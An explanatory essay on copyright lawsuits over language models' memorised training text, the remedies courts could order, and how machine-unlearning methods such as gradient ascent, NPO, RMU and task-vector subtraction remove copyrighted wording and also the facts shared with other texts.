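For its main figure, OpenAI's expert searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim reproductions, or 0.00012%. The publishers' experts arrived at rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. For books, OpenAI gives a maximum rate of 0.00007% and says the reproductions typically involve a few dozen words.

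These figures suggest that few people use ChatGPT to read old news articles, but they are a poor measure of what the models have memorised. Most of those conversations had nothing to do with any article in the lawsuit, so they did not test whether the model could recite one. Even a low rate can also produce many reproductions at OpenAI's scale. At 1.2 reproductions per million conversations, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200.

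Both sides also tried to force the models to produce articles:

| Who ran the test | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Asked about 710 random articles, collecting over 68,000 outputs | No reproduction |
| OpenAI's expert | Sent over 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 random articles | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Experts for the *Times*, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Sent over 250 million prompts, partly to non-public models | Parts of under 2.6% of their articles, and on average under 4.4% of the text of each |

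OpenAI points out that the 4.4% average is well below the 16% of a book that researchers recovered from Google Books, a search service that the Second Circuit nonetheless held to be fair use in 2015. The comparison helps OpenAI on fair use, but the average can hide articles that a model has memorised almost entirely, as averages did in the book studies. If the share of articles affected were close to 2.6% across all 10.8 million works, about 280,000 works would be affected.

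The publishers dispute the conversation sample itself. In The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), filed in July, they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, arguing that OpenAI had violated court orders and failed to preserve output logs. They also want the court to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their work. In March, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million further logs from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitated books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those logs would show how often the models recited articles when no filter blocked the output.

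The publishers also object to the copying of whole articles for training, not only to verbatim outputs. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the *Times* disputes that this copying was transformative. The *Times* says *Bartz* and *Kadrey* differ from its case because the plaintiffs in them did not show outputs competing with their work. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI replied in October that the publishers had confused training with ChatGPT's separate browsing feature, and that the Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS did not apply.

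OpenAI also calls the articles highly factual and lists some with almost no protection, such as sports results from 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Olympics. It is right about those, but its argument doesn't extend to a long investigation like the one on taxi medallions.

The authors also complain about piracy. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from Library Genesis, an unauthorised online library, but argues that the downloads were part of a single transformative use. The authors want Stein to reject that defence, and in their motion they call ChatGPT's models an "existential threat" to people who write and publish books, as MLex's *OpenAI built models on 'mass piracy' posing 'existential threat'* (2026) reports. In *Bartz*, Alsup had ruled against Anthropic on a similar issue, holding that training did not excuse keeping a permanent library of pirated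 books.

The US government sided with OpenAI on training in a statement filed on 1 September, apparently its first intervention in a case of this kind, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The statement, reproduced in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), is only advisory. The government argues that a court must assess each use separately, and that ChatGPT's outputs therefore have no bearing on whether training was fair. It also rejects Chhabria's dilution theory, on the grounds that copyright does not protect a genre from competition.

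The government divides a model's development into collecting data, training on it and producing outputs. A memorised article doesn't fit easily into this scheme, because the copy is made during training and stays in the model whether or not anyone asks for it. According to the statement, training reveals nothing to the public. That is reasonable for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, but Meta made the weights of Llama 3.1 70B available to anyone who wanted them, and those weights contain a nearly complete Harry Potter novel.

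Stein had not ruled by early November 2026, according to Rijo.

### What a court could order

If the publishers win, they can ask for statutory damages without proving their actual loss. US law normally sets these at $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed. At the minimum, damages for 10.8 million works would be $8.1 billion, though OpenAI disputes who owns many of the articles, whether the publishers registered them properly, and whether each article counts as a separate work.

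Plaintiffs can also ask for an injunction, an order to stop infringing. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a plaintiff has had to show that money would not repair the harm and that an injunction would be fair to both sides and to the public. *eBay* was a patent case, but courts also apply its test to copyright. An injunction against reproducing listed articles could let OpenAI choose how to comply, and it might use a filter.

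Under Section 503 of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 503), a court may impound infringing copies (take them into custody) while a case is pending, and may order their "destruction or other reasonable disposition" in a final judgment. The section also covers moulds, film negatives and "other articles" that can reproduce such copies. A court could therefore order a model destroyed without calling it a copy, if it found that people could use the model to make infringing copies. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that such an article can also be a copy, even though the statute lists the two separately, since a photographic negative is clearly both.

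In its original complaint, the *Times* asked for the destruction of every GPT model and training set that incorporated its work. Such an order would also destroy everything the models had learned from other texts, along with facts that the *Times* does not own. The word "may" gives a judge discretion to refuse. The US government argues in a footnote that any remedy must go no further than the plaintiffs need, and that a "tiny sliver" of unusual outputs could not justify shutting down a model's other uses. In 2021, however, the Federal Trade Commission did make a photo-storage company, Everalbum, delete facial-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures, in a case about privacy and consumer deception.

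Anthropic's settlement with the authors in *Bartz* was much narrower. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, but not the models it had trained. The settlement also left authors free to sue over infringing outputs.

The Munich court granted an injunction and left the amount of damages for later. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court acknowledged OpenAI could not easily take training data out of a model, but held that OpenAI was responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm suggests filters, licences, or retraining for future versions. A filter would stop the lyrics from appearing in answers but would not end the infringement the court found in the model itself. That leaves a licence or a change to the weights, and GEMA would prefer the licence. HODL FM's *ChatGPT violated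 German authors' rights* reports that GEMA's lawyer Kai Welp said after the verdict that the aim was to be paid, not to take anything off the market.

None of these courts has ordered unlearning or offered it to a developer in place of destruction, and the main parties have not asked for it. The US statute seems to allow it, because a judge could treat removing memorised articles from a model as a "reasonable disposition" of the infringing copies, much as a publisher might cut an infringing chapter from its unsold books and keep the rest.

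Proving that the articles had gone would be difficult, and what OpenAI would have to show depends on whose view of copies is right. If Haviv and colleagues are right, it would mainly have to show that realistic prompting no longer produces the articles. The standard is much harder to meet if Cooper and Grimmelmann are right. They say that no known method guarantees that a model has not memorised a text it trained on, and the statute's definition of a copy includes methods of fixing a work "later developed". They compare memorised text to the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in the year 79, which held their writing for nearly two thousand years before anyone could read it without unrolling them. On their view, a model could pass every extraction test available at the time of the judgment and still be a copy.

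## What exactly should the model forget?

Before engineers can remove a work from a model, somebody has to specify what counts as removed. A legal complaint names whole works, but copyright covers only part of each. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, doubt that anyone can turn substantial similarity into a precise algorithm, because judges differ over which elements of a work are expressive. There are three plausible targets:

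- Under the wording target, the model forgets exact and near-exact passages of the work and keeps everything else.
- Under the exclusive-content target, the model forgets everything it could have learned only from the forget set. In symbols this is *K*<sub>f</sub> \ *K*<sub>r</sub>, meaning whatever is in *K*<sub>f</sub> but not in *K*<sub>r</sub>.
- Under the expression target, the model forgets the wording and also the protected plot, characters and structure.

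The invented report of the Corrin footbridge can serve as the news example. For fiction, here is a passage from an invented novel:

> Every evening at six Odile Marrant wound the clock in the customs house, though no ship had called since the harbour silted up. She kept the drowned captains' letters in the flour bin and answered them, one a night, in their widows' handwriting. On St Lucy's Day, 13 December, she opened a letter that asked after a daughter left with the nuns at Pell. Odile put the pen down. The nuns at Pell had brought her up, and had never said where she came from.

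Suppose the retain set contains two related texts. One is the rival outlet's short report, which says that 312 homes lost power and that residents had wanted the bridge closed since March. The other is an encyclopedia entry on the novel, which says that Odile answers drowned captains' letters and discovers one of the captains was her father.

| Text | Element | Wording target | Exclusive-content target | Expression target |
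|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 312 households lost power (also in the rival's report) | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| News | The exact sentence stating that fact | Forget | Forget | Keep, because of merger |
| News | The bridge's 61 years of use (only here) | Keep | Forget | Keep |
| News | Ruth Ossery's remark, word for word | Forget | Forget | Keep, because the reporter did not compose it |
| News | "like a dropped comb", within its passage | Forget | Forget | Forget |
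| News | The selection and order of events | Keep | Forget | Forget, if the copy is close |
| Novel | The sentences themselves | Forget | Forget | Forget |
| Novel | Odile answers drowned captains' letters (also in the encyclopedia) | Keep | Keep | Forget, as part of the story |
| Novel | She keeps them in the flour bin (only here) | Keep | Forget | Forget, as part of the story |
| Novel | St Lucy's Day is 13 December | Keep | Keep | Keep |
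| Novel | An orphan finds out who her father was | Keep | Keep | Keep |

### Wording alone

In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) use the wording target. Their benchmark aims to stop a model from reproducing certain songs or books by pushing the probability of each exact continuation below 0.001. They say this should not require erasing information about a work's author, plot, genre or cultural context. To check, they had a language model write 12,088 questions about the content of the songs and books. One question is where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, and the correct answer is "cupboard under the stairs".

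Harry's cupboard is an invented detail, which counts as expression, not fact, under *Castle Rock*. A model that can answer thousands of such questions has kept much of Rowling's invented world, and the benchmark counts any loss of it as damage. A method that removed Rowling's plot along with her sentences would score worse than one that left the plot alone. This is consistent with the aim of stopping verbatim output, but a high score gives little information about non-literal copying. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of infringement under EU law, found that unlearning brought exact matches down to zero, but the outputs still resembled the originals in narrative structure and world-building.

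The wording target also removes text that the author doesn't own. Jha and colleagues mention "Red Terror", a song by The Weeknd that quotes a poem from 1910. A method that suppresses every line of the song also suppresses the poem, just as it would suppress Ossery's remark in the bridge report. Losing quotations can also hurt the developer. EU law permits proportionate quotation with attribution. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* points out that if a model stops quoting, its developer may lose this possible defence while the model's paraphrases still resemble the work.

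Merger is another reason to leave some exact wording in place. *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022) offers a way to measure how little a copyist gains from a sentence like the one about the 312 households. It compares the shortest program that can produce the alleged copy using the original with the shortest that can produce it without the original's protected parts. Both programs are given the facts and other unprotected material, which don't count toward their length. The difference in length, with a small allowance for running time, measures how much the copy depends on protected expression.

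Suppose there are 16 reasonable ways to state that 312 households lost power. A program without the original can list all 16 and use four bits to pick one, so having the original saves it only about that much. A page of the novel has so many possible wordings that having the original would save far more. Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so Scheffler and colleagues would have each side in a lawsuit submit the shortest one it can find. Courts would still do the filtration first. For unlearning, a developer might get much the same effect from the cruder rule of ignoring matches of under 50 tokens, because sentences that can be worded in only a few ways tend to be short and would mostly be left alone.

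### Content found in only one source

The exclusive-content target is based on retraining without the work. Jeung and colleagues test it by asking questions that can be answered only from the forget set, and they count a lower score as better unlearning. A model is therefore penalised for knowing a fact that nobody owns, such as the bridge's 61 years.

Material can appear in only one source without being protected by copyright, and this happens most often with original research. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen et al., 2023) gives the example of *Nash v. CBS*. Jay Robert Nash argued in several books that the gangster John Dillinger had survived his supposed killing by the FBI, and he collected evidence such as physical differences between Dillinger and the corpse. CBS used the theory in a television drama and won the case because Nash had presented it as history.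 If a developer unlearned Nash's books under the exclusive-content target, the model would forget both the theory and the evidence unless a retained text repeated them. Facts that are harder to find are less likely to have been reported elsewhere, so this target in effect restores the "sweat of the brow" protection that the Supreme Court rejected in *Feist*.

The same target also keeps Odile's story, because the encyclopedia repeats it. Elkin-Koren and colleagues describe a similar problem with pictures. Andy Warhol based 16 portraits of the singer Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph could still produce an image that infringes Goldsmith's copyright.

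The exclusive-content target can reasonably be defended as a remedy. If a developer copied an article unlawfully, a court might not want the developer to keep anything it gained by doing so, even a fact that copyright doesn't protect. But removing that fact would penalize the developer for how it got the fact, which would need a justification beyond the article's copyright. The target is also practical because researchers can test it in small experiments by retraining a model without the forget set, and they don't need a lawyer to mark up the text.

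### Protected plot and character

The expression target follows the boundary the law draws. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey, similarly says that copyright removal should suppress protected expression but spare ordinary language and public-domain concepts. However, it includes artistic style among the things a developer might remove for copyright reasons. Copyright does not protect style, so a novelist who asked a developer to make a model forget how she writes would be asking for more than the law gives her.

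No program can decide which plots and characters are protected. Bogen and colleagues note that copying a feature such as a colour scheme may matter for one work but not for another. They also expect attempts at this kind of removal to remove too much. To stop a model from drawing something too close to Mickey Mouse, engineers might have to make it forget other cartoon mice.

Even a perfect list of protected elements would not determine what to delete. Critics may describe a novel's plot and parodists may imitate its characters, and Bogen and colleagues say that no unlearning method they examined can distinguish such fair uses from infringing ones. Removing all information about Odile would leave a model unable to help anyone review the book. The expression target therefore makes more sense as a limit on what the model reproduces than on what it retains. A test for it would check whether the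 model writes long retellings or unauthorised sequels, not whether it can identify where Odile keeps the letters.

For most news articles, the wording target comes closest to what copyright law protects, provided that the developer leaves alone merged sentences, whose ideas can be expressed in only a few ways, and checks separately for paraphrases that follow an article's structure. For novels, the wording target misses much of what the law protects.

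### Near access-freeness

Some computer scientists have tried to avoid marking up works by comparing a model with one that never saw the work. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, start from the requirement that a plaintiff show both access to the work and substantial similarity. They reason that if a model without access would have been about as likely to write the same text, any resemblance is probably a coincidence.

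For each copyrighted work *C*, someone chooses a "safe" model, safe<sub>*C*</sub>, that trained without access to *C*. In the stricter of two versions, a model *p* is *k*-near access-free if, for every work *C*, prompt *x* and output *y*,

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2<sup>*k*</sup> × safe<sub>*C*</sub>(*y* | *x*)

The number *k* is measured in bits. Adding up the inequality over all outputs substantially similar to *C* gives the same bound on the chance of producing any of them. If *k* is 20, *p* can be up to about a million times as likely as the safe model to copy. Even then, if the safe model assigns each token of a 50-token passage a probability of one in eight, it produces the passage with probability 2<sup>−150</sup>, so *p* produces it with probability at most 2<sup>−130</sup>, which is negligible.

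Training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much computation. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two and train one model on each half. For each possible output, they take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescale the results to add up to one. If a work is in only one half, the model trained on the other half assigns its text a tiny probability, and so does the combined model. Both models learn ordinary English, so the combined model can still produce it. In an experiment with models of 350 million parameters, the combined model predicted text slightly better than the models trained on each half, with a loss of 3.16 against 3.2.

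However, losing a rare fact barely changes the average loss. If only one article reports the bridge's 61 years, one of the two models is trained without the figure, and the combined model's prediction is roughly the same as that model's. Even a fact reported in two articles may be lost, because a random split has an even chance of putting both in the same half. This method therefore loses exclusive facts, as the exclusive-content target does, and also some shared facts.

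A larger *k* would let short facts through. Suppose the safe model assigns "61" a probability of 0.01 and the full model assigns it 0.9. The ratio is 90, which uses about 6.5 bits, far less than a copied paragraph. Vyas and colleagues rely on this difference when they say that a leak of a few bits is unlikely to infringe. But *k* limits how much a model takes from a work, whatever the kind of material. A hundred such facts in one answer would require about 650 bits and still be free to copy, whereas an important plot twist might require very few.

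Elkin-Koren and colleagues consider training the safe model on the work but having it keep only what copyright doesn't protect. They show that this is difficult because the final model must stay close to every safe model at once, so it will suppress anything one safe model learns from the work unless all the others have learned it too. A developer could in principle preserve plain facts by giving every safe model a restatement of them. But someone would have to write the restatements, which requires the filtration that the definition was supposed to avoid.

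Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that people must set *k*, which may differ between poems and images, and decide which other texts share a work's protected content, so that the safe model doesn't learn it from them. The definition also covers only outputs. Their final model may contain a full description of its training data, so meeting the definition would not answer a complaint that the weights are a copy.

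The legal reasoning is also flawed. Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann objected that copyists cannot defend themselves by saying they would have copied the work from somewhere else anyway. Bogen and colleagues add that comparing a model with a retrained one is weak evidence for either side, because the retrained model may have learned the work from another copy, and chance alone can change a model's answers.

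### Cohen's clean room

Cohen (2026) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a near access-free model can still reproduce its training data word for word. One proof uses the method of splitting the data in two. Cohen imagines a training procedure that also builds a lookup table, which matches a description of each work's unprotected ideas to the work's full text. When a user enters such a description as the prompt, the model whose half contains the work returns it with probability one, while the other model gives it a tiny probability. The lower of the two probabilities is therefore zero for every output except the work, and rescaling raises the work's probability to one. The guarantee technically holds because *k* varies with the prompt in this method and is huge for this prompt.

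Fixing *k* in advance doesn't solve the problem, because each answer can still reveal up to *k* bits. Cohen constructs a model from which a user can recover the entire training set over many prompts. Nobody would train such models in practice, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful. But Cohen also cites some experimental evidence of weakness. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image generator by repeatedly prompting it with a picture's original caption and keeping the closest result. This raised the rate of infringing images from 0.40% to 13.64%, although their version of the protection differed somewhat from the original.

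Cohen's alternative is named after a reverse-engineering practice in which one team writes down what a product does, and a second team that has never seen the product builds a new one from that description. Altai did something similar when it had other programmers rewrite the code copied from Computer Associates.

The definition includes the user as well as the model, since a user can make almost any model infringe by pasting in a novel and asking for it back. For each copyrighted work *c*, the clean room is an imagined setting in which the same person uses a model trained without *c* and without any text that derives from *c* in a way that matters to copyright. A user is β-blameless if, for every *c*, their chance of producing something substantially similar to *c*, or to a copyrighted work that the training data never drew on, is at most β in the clean room. A training method is (κ, β)-clean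 if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying any copyrighted work with the real model. The definition covers everything the user does, including repeated prompts and prompts based on a work's ideas.

Cohen also proves that differential privacy, an existing technique, can meet this standard. It adds randomness to training so that including or excluding any one item changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>, in its simplest form. If no more than one item in the training data derives from any given copyrighted work, the technique guarantees a κ of about *e*<sup>ε</sup> × *N* × β, where *N* is the number of copyrighted works that the data draws on. With ε at 5 and *N* at 200,000, κ is about 30 million times β. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepted a 10% risk of copying would therefore need a β of about three in a billion. Cohen gives one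 in a million for this example, which doesn't follow from the formula. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so the guarantee is weak at this scale.

It is also hard to use. Cohen calls it hopeless to prepare a collection large enough to train a language model from scratch, but thinks preparing tens of thousands of items for fine-tuning could be feasible. Neither the user nor anyone else can check whether the user is blameless.

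The proofs assume that someone has already settled the main legal questions, which are which works are substantially similar, which parts of a work are unprotected ideas, and which texts derive from which others. Cohen deliberately leaves these questions open so that the proofs hold however a court answers them. A developer would need actual answers about derivation before training.

The clean-room definition handles facts better than near access-freeness does because it limits only outputs that are substantially similar to a copyrighted work. A model could meet it and still say that the bridge had stood for 61 years. But differential privacy limits the influence of everything in an article, including its facts. If a user would get an exclusive fact right 0.01% of the time with a model trained without the article, training on the article with ε at 5 could raise that to about 1.5% at most.

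## How do unlearning methods work, and why do facts go with the text?

Near access-freeness and differential privacy both constrain how a developer trains a model. A developer who receives a complaint about a work in an already trained model has to alter the existing weights. Most methods for doing this train the model a little further to make the forget set less probable. They differ mainly in how they preserve the model's other abilities, and nearly all of them affect a text's facts as well as its wording.

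### Gradient ascent

The simplest method, gradient ascent, shifts the model's weights to raise the loss, −log *p*, on each token of the forget set. This reverses ordinary training, which lowers the loss, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* that it should roughly undo what the model learned from those texts.

In practice, gradient ascent soon wrecks the model. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Each training step changes the score of the actual next token by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is that token's probability. Ordinary training raises *p* towards 1, so the changes shrink and the model stabilises, but gradient ascent lowers *p* towards 0, so the changes grow. The value of 1 − *p* is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99, and 0.999 for one with a probability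 of 0.001. Gradient ascent therefore barely affects a well-memorised passage at first, and makes the largest changes once the passage has gone.

Zhang and colleagues observed this result on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. When they removed two authors, gradient ascent did best after six steps and then deteriorated sharply. When they removed ten, the model's general abilities soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. Stopping early would help, but the right moment varied from case to case, and they could find no pattern.

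### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to slow this collapse. They adapted it from a way of training chatbots on pairs of answers, in which the model learns to favour the answer that people preferred. NPO has no preferred answers and treats every text in the forget set as a rejected one. Let *r* be the probability that the current model gives a text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is the average over the forget set of

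(2/β) × log(1 + *r*<sup>β</sup>)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss shrinks as the text becomes less probable, but it can never fall below zero. Gradient ascent has no such floor.

A training step under NPO is a gradient ascent step with a weight on each text:

*w* = 2*r*<sup>β</sup> / (1 + *r*<sup>β</sup>)

At the start *r* is 1, so the weight is 1 and the two methods agree. As the text becomes less probable, the weight falls. With β at 0.1 it takes these values:

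| Fall in the text's log-probability | *r* | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 0.24 |
| 50 | 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup> | 0.013 |

Suppose a model produces a 50-token passage about once in 200 attempts. If unlearning lowers the natural log of the passage's probability by 20, the probability falls to about 10<sup>−11</sup>, and nobody could extract the passage by sampling. By then, NPO has cut the weight on its updates to a quarter of the initial value. But that weight depends on the probability of the whole text, so in a longer text the same fall lowers each passage's probability less. Spread over 500 tokens, it lowers each 50-token passage only from 0.005 to about 0.0007, just under the threshold that Cooper and colleagues use for extraction.

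If β is close to zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. NPO gives a whole text one weight, which shrinks as the model forgets the text. Within the text, that weight applies to a date as much as to a turn of phrase.

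### Penalties that protect the retain set

Developers usually combine either method with a penalty for damage to the retain set. One penalty is the ordinary prediction loss on retained texts, which means that the model goes on training normally on them while it unlearns the others. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the original. For each position in a retained text, it is

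Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*<sub>new</sub>(*v*) × log(*p*<sub>new</sub>(*v*) / *p*<sub>old</sub>(*v*))

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The prediction loss considers only the token that actually came next, whereas the KL penalty also preserves the original model's view of the alternatives.

As Zhang and colleagues expected, a retain penalty protected the model's other abilities. It also improved forgetting, up to a point, which surprised them. They guess that the penalty preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes particular facts. The model trained with both answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences of the usual form, but with the wrong details.

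That suits TOFU, where the facts are the target, but it is nearly the opposite of what copyright requires. The invented report of the Corrin footbridge says, "For 61 years the bridge had taken children to school." A model that unlearned the report this way might write that the bridge had taken children to school for 40 years. It would keep the newspaper's phrasing but get wrong a fact that the newspaper doesn't own.

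### Scrambling and subtracting

Other methods do not aim directly at the probability of the text. Between input and output, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer recalculates. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes these lists at one layer. It minimises

‖*h*(*x*<sub>f</sub>) − *c u*‖² + α ‖*h*(*x*<sub>r</sub>) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>r</sub>)‖²

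Here *h* is the new model's list for a token and *h*<sub>0</sub> the original model's, *x*<sub>f</sub> and *x*<sub>r</sub> are tokens from the forget and retain sets, *u* is a fixed random direction, and *c* and α are numbers that the developer chooses. The first term pushes the lists for forget-set text towards noise, so the later layers receive little usable information. The second keeps the lists for retained text close to what they were. Li and colleagues designed RMU to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, where it hardly matters if everything on the subject becomes noise. This is a serious problem for a news article, because the noise replaces the facts as well as the wording.

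Task-vector subtraction works on the weights. The developer first trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, which makes it know those texts better. The difference between the copy's weights and the original's is the task vector, and the developer subtracts it from the original:

θ<sub>unlearned</sub> = θ<sub>original</sub> − (θ<sub>fine-tuned</sub> − θ<sub>original</sub>)

If the extra training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, unlearning subtracts that 0.03 increase from the original weight, leaving 0.47. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied this to books, removing them one after another as a developer would if complaints kept arriving. The weights drift a little further with each removal. They removed ten books from a Llama model but stopped after six with a Mistral model, because many of the methods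 they were comparing had ruined it by then. Their own version limits the drift by changing only the weights that respond most strongly to the book.

The extra training teaches the copy the book's facts and plot along with its sentences, so the subtraction removes them all. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, note that subtracting one task can also harm the model's performance on a similar one. To avoid this, they estimate which directions of change the two tasks share and leave those out of the subtraction. In principle, this approach could preserve shared facts, but someone must first supply texts that state those facts without the book's wording.

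### Who's Harry Potter?

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), published by Microsoft researchers in October 2023, was the first well-known attempt to make a language model forget a copyrighted work. It tried to remove J.K. Rowling's novels from Meta's Llama 2 7B. Eldan and Russinovich rejected gradient ascent, which trains the model to assign the text a lower probability, for two reasons. In "Hello. My name is Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly teaches the model that people don't give their names after "my name is". And when the model almost always names Ron as Harry's best friend, lowering the probability of "Ron" takes many steps and then produces "Hermione" instead.

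They wanted instead to teach the model what it would have predicted if it had never read the books. To estimate this, they trained a copy further on the novels and on computer-written discussions of them. This "reinforced" model brings up Harry Potter even when the prompt barely hints at it. Tokens whose scores rise in the reinforced model are probably specific to the books, so the researchers lowered them:

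*v*<sub>generic</sub> = *v*<sub>original</sub> − α × max(0, *v*<sub>reinforced</sub> − *v*<sub>original</sub>)

The method uses α = 5. Suppose the original model scores "Ron" at 10 and "her" at 6, and the reinforced model raises "Ron" to 11.5 and leaves "her" at 6. The generic score for "Ron" is then 10 − 5 × 1.5 = 2.5, which is lower than the score for "her". The method fails when the original model already scores "Ron" so high that reinforcement adds nothing.

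The researchers therefore also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive terms and suggest ordinary replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the original model on the altered text and combined its predictions with the adjustment from the reinforced model. They then trained the original model to make the resulting predictions when it saw Rowling's real text. Its most likely next word after "Harry Potter studies" changed from "magic" to "the".

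Eldan and Russinovich reported that about an hour of computing on one graphics processor had "effectively" erased the model's ability to recall the Harry Potter books. Its score for familiarity with them fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its largest drop on seven standard tests of general ability was from 0.440 to 0.414. They acknowledged a few leaks, including "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, and released the model so that others could look for more.

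Others soon found that the model still knew things about the books. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, ran about a dozen prompts on a home computer, and the model explained that "muggle" came from the Harry Potter series "by Terry Pratchett". Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the model more thoroughly in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. It scored as less familiar with the books on the original familiarity measure, even when they prompted it in Spanish or Russian. But that measure gives higher scores to text full of Potter-specific terms, which the training had specifically discouraged. On short trivia questions about the books, the model did at least as well as it had before unlearning. For easy questions, the researchers could also read the right answer from its internal activity as accurately as before.

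Lynch and colleagues also found losses in neighbouring subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports a more severe case, in which the model's answer to one prompt about the series was that Rowling did not write it, and its answer to another was that no such series exists. Rowling's authorship is a fact that many texts repeat and nobody owns. The model had lost that fact but could still answer trivia about her invented world, which is her expression under *Castle Rock*.

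This should not have surprised the researchers, who had put encyclopedia-style entries about the books into the forget set. In their blog post, Eldan and Russinovich warned that the method might erase general knowledge, such as Wikipedia's articles on the series, and said the developer could retrain the model on it. That is feasible for one famous series, but a developer who unlearned a newspaper's archive would first have to find out which facts the model had lost. Eldan and Russinovich also expected the method to work less well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive terms to replace.

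### Why the facts go too

This collateral forgetting has two causes. The first is that the unlearning loss covers every token of a document. In "By breakfast 312 households on the east bank had no power", gradient ascent lowers the probability of "312" after "By breakfast", but also of "households" after "312" and "power" after "had no". The token "312" carries a fact that the rival outlet also reported, while the others are ordinary English. The formulas for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU don't distinguish between them.

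The second is that different texts depend on the same weights. The gradient of a text's loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Let *g*<sub>f</sub> be the gradient for a text in the forget set and *g*<sub>r</sub> the gradient for some other text. A small gradient ascent step of size η changes the other text's loss by approximately

η × (*g*<sub>f</sub> · *g*<sub>r</sub>)

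The dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding the products. For an unrelated text, the products mostly cancel out. For the rival's report of the bridge, the sum is positive, because training on either report would shift many of the same weights in the same direction to make "312" more likely. Unlearning one report therefore damages what the model learned from the other.

Experiments fit this account. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) found that the differences between an unlearned image classifier and a retrained one were concentrated on examples similar to the forgotten ones. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in language models, where answers in the retain set got worse the closer they were to the forget set in the model's internal representation. Few texts are closer to an article than another report of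 the same event, so the facts they share are among the knowledge most at risk of being lost.

Well-connected facts are vulnerable for a similar reason. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that facts with many strong links to others were the easiest for a model to recall before unlearning, but the least likely to survive gradient ascent with a KL penalty. The suggested explanation is that such a fact shares its weights with many other facts in the forget set, so unlearning disturbs those weights repeatedly.

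Memorised wording is just as hard to isolate. In experiments for *Memorization Sinks* (2025), removing odd artificial sequences from a model did little harm, but removing memorised natural prose tended to damage its general language ability. The paper's theoretical analysis suggests that training tends to store natural text by reusing the features that the model uses for language in general.

A retain penalty counteracts the damage, but only for what the retain set contains. If the set includes the rival's report, one part of the loss lowers the probability of "312" while another raises it, and the outcome depends on how the developer balances them. If the set is a random sample of web text, it probably includes nothing about Corrin, in which case the penalty doesn't protect the fact.

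### Choosing what to forget, token by token

Recent methods try to reduce the damage by giving each token its own weight, from 0 (leave alone) to 1 (forget). In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) base the weight on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its prediction over possible next tokens. They find that entropy is higher for informative tokens than for grammatical ones. But when a model can recite a passage, it predicts almost every token with near certainty, so entropy should be low throughout and do little to distinguish the two kinds of token.

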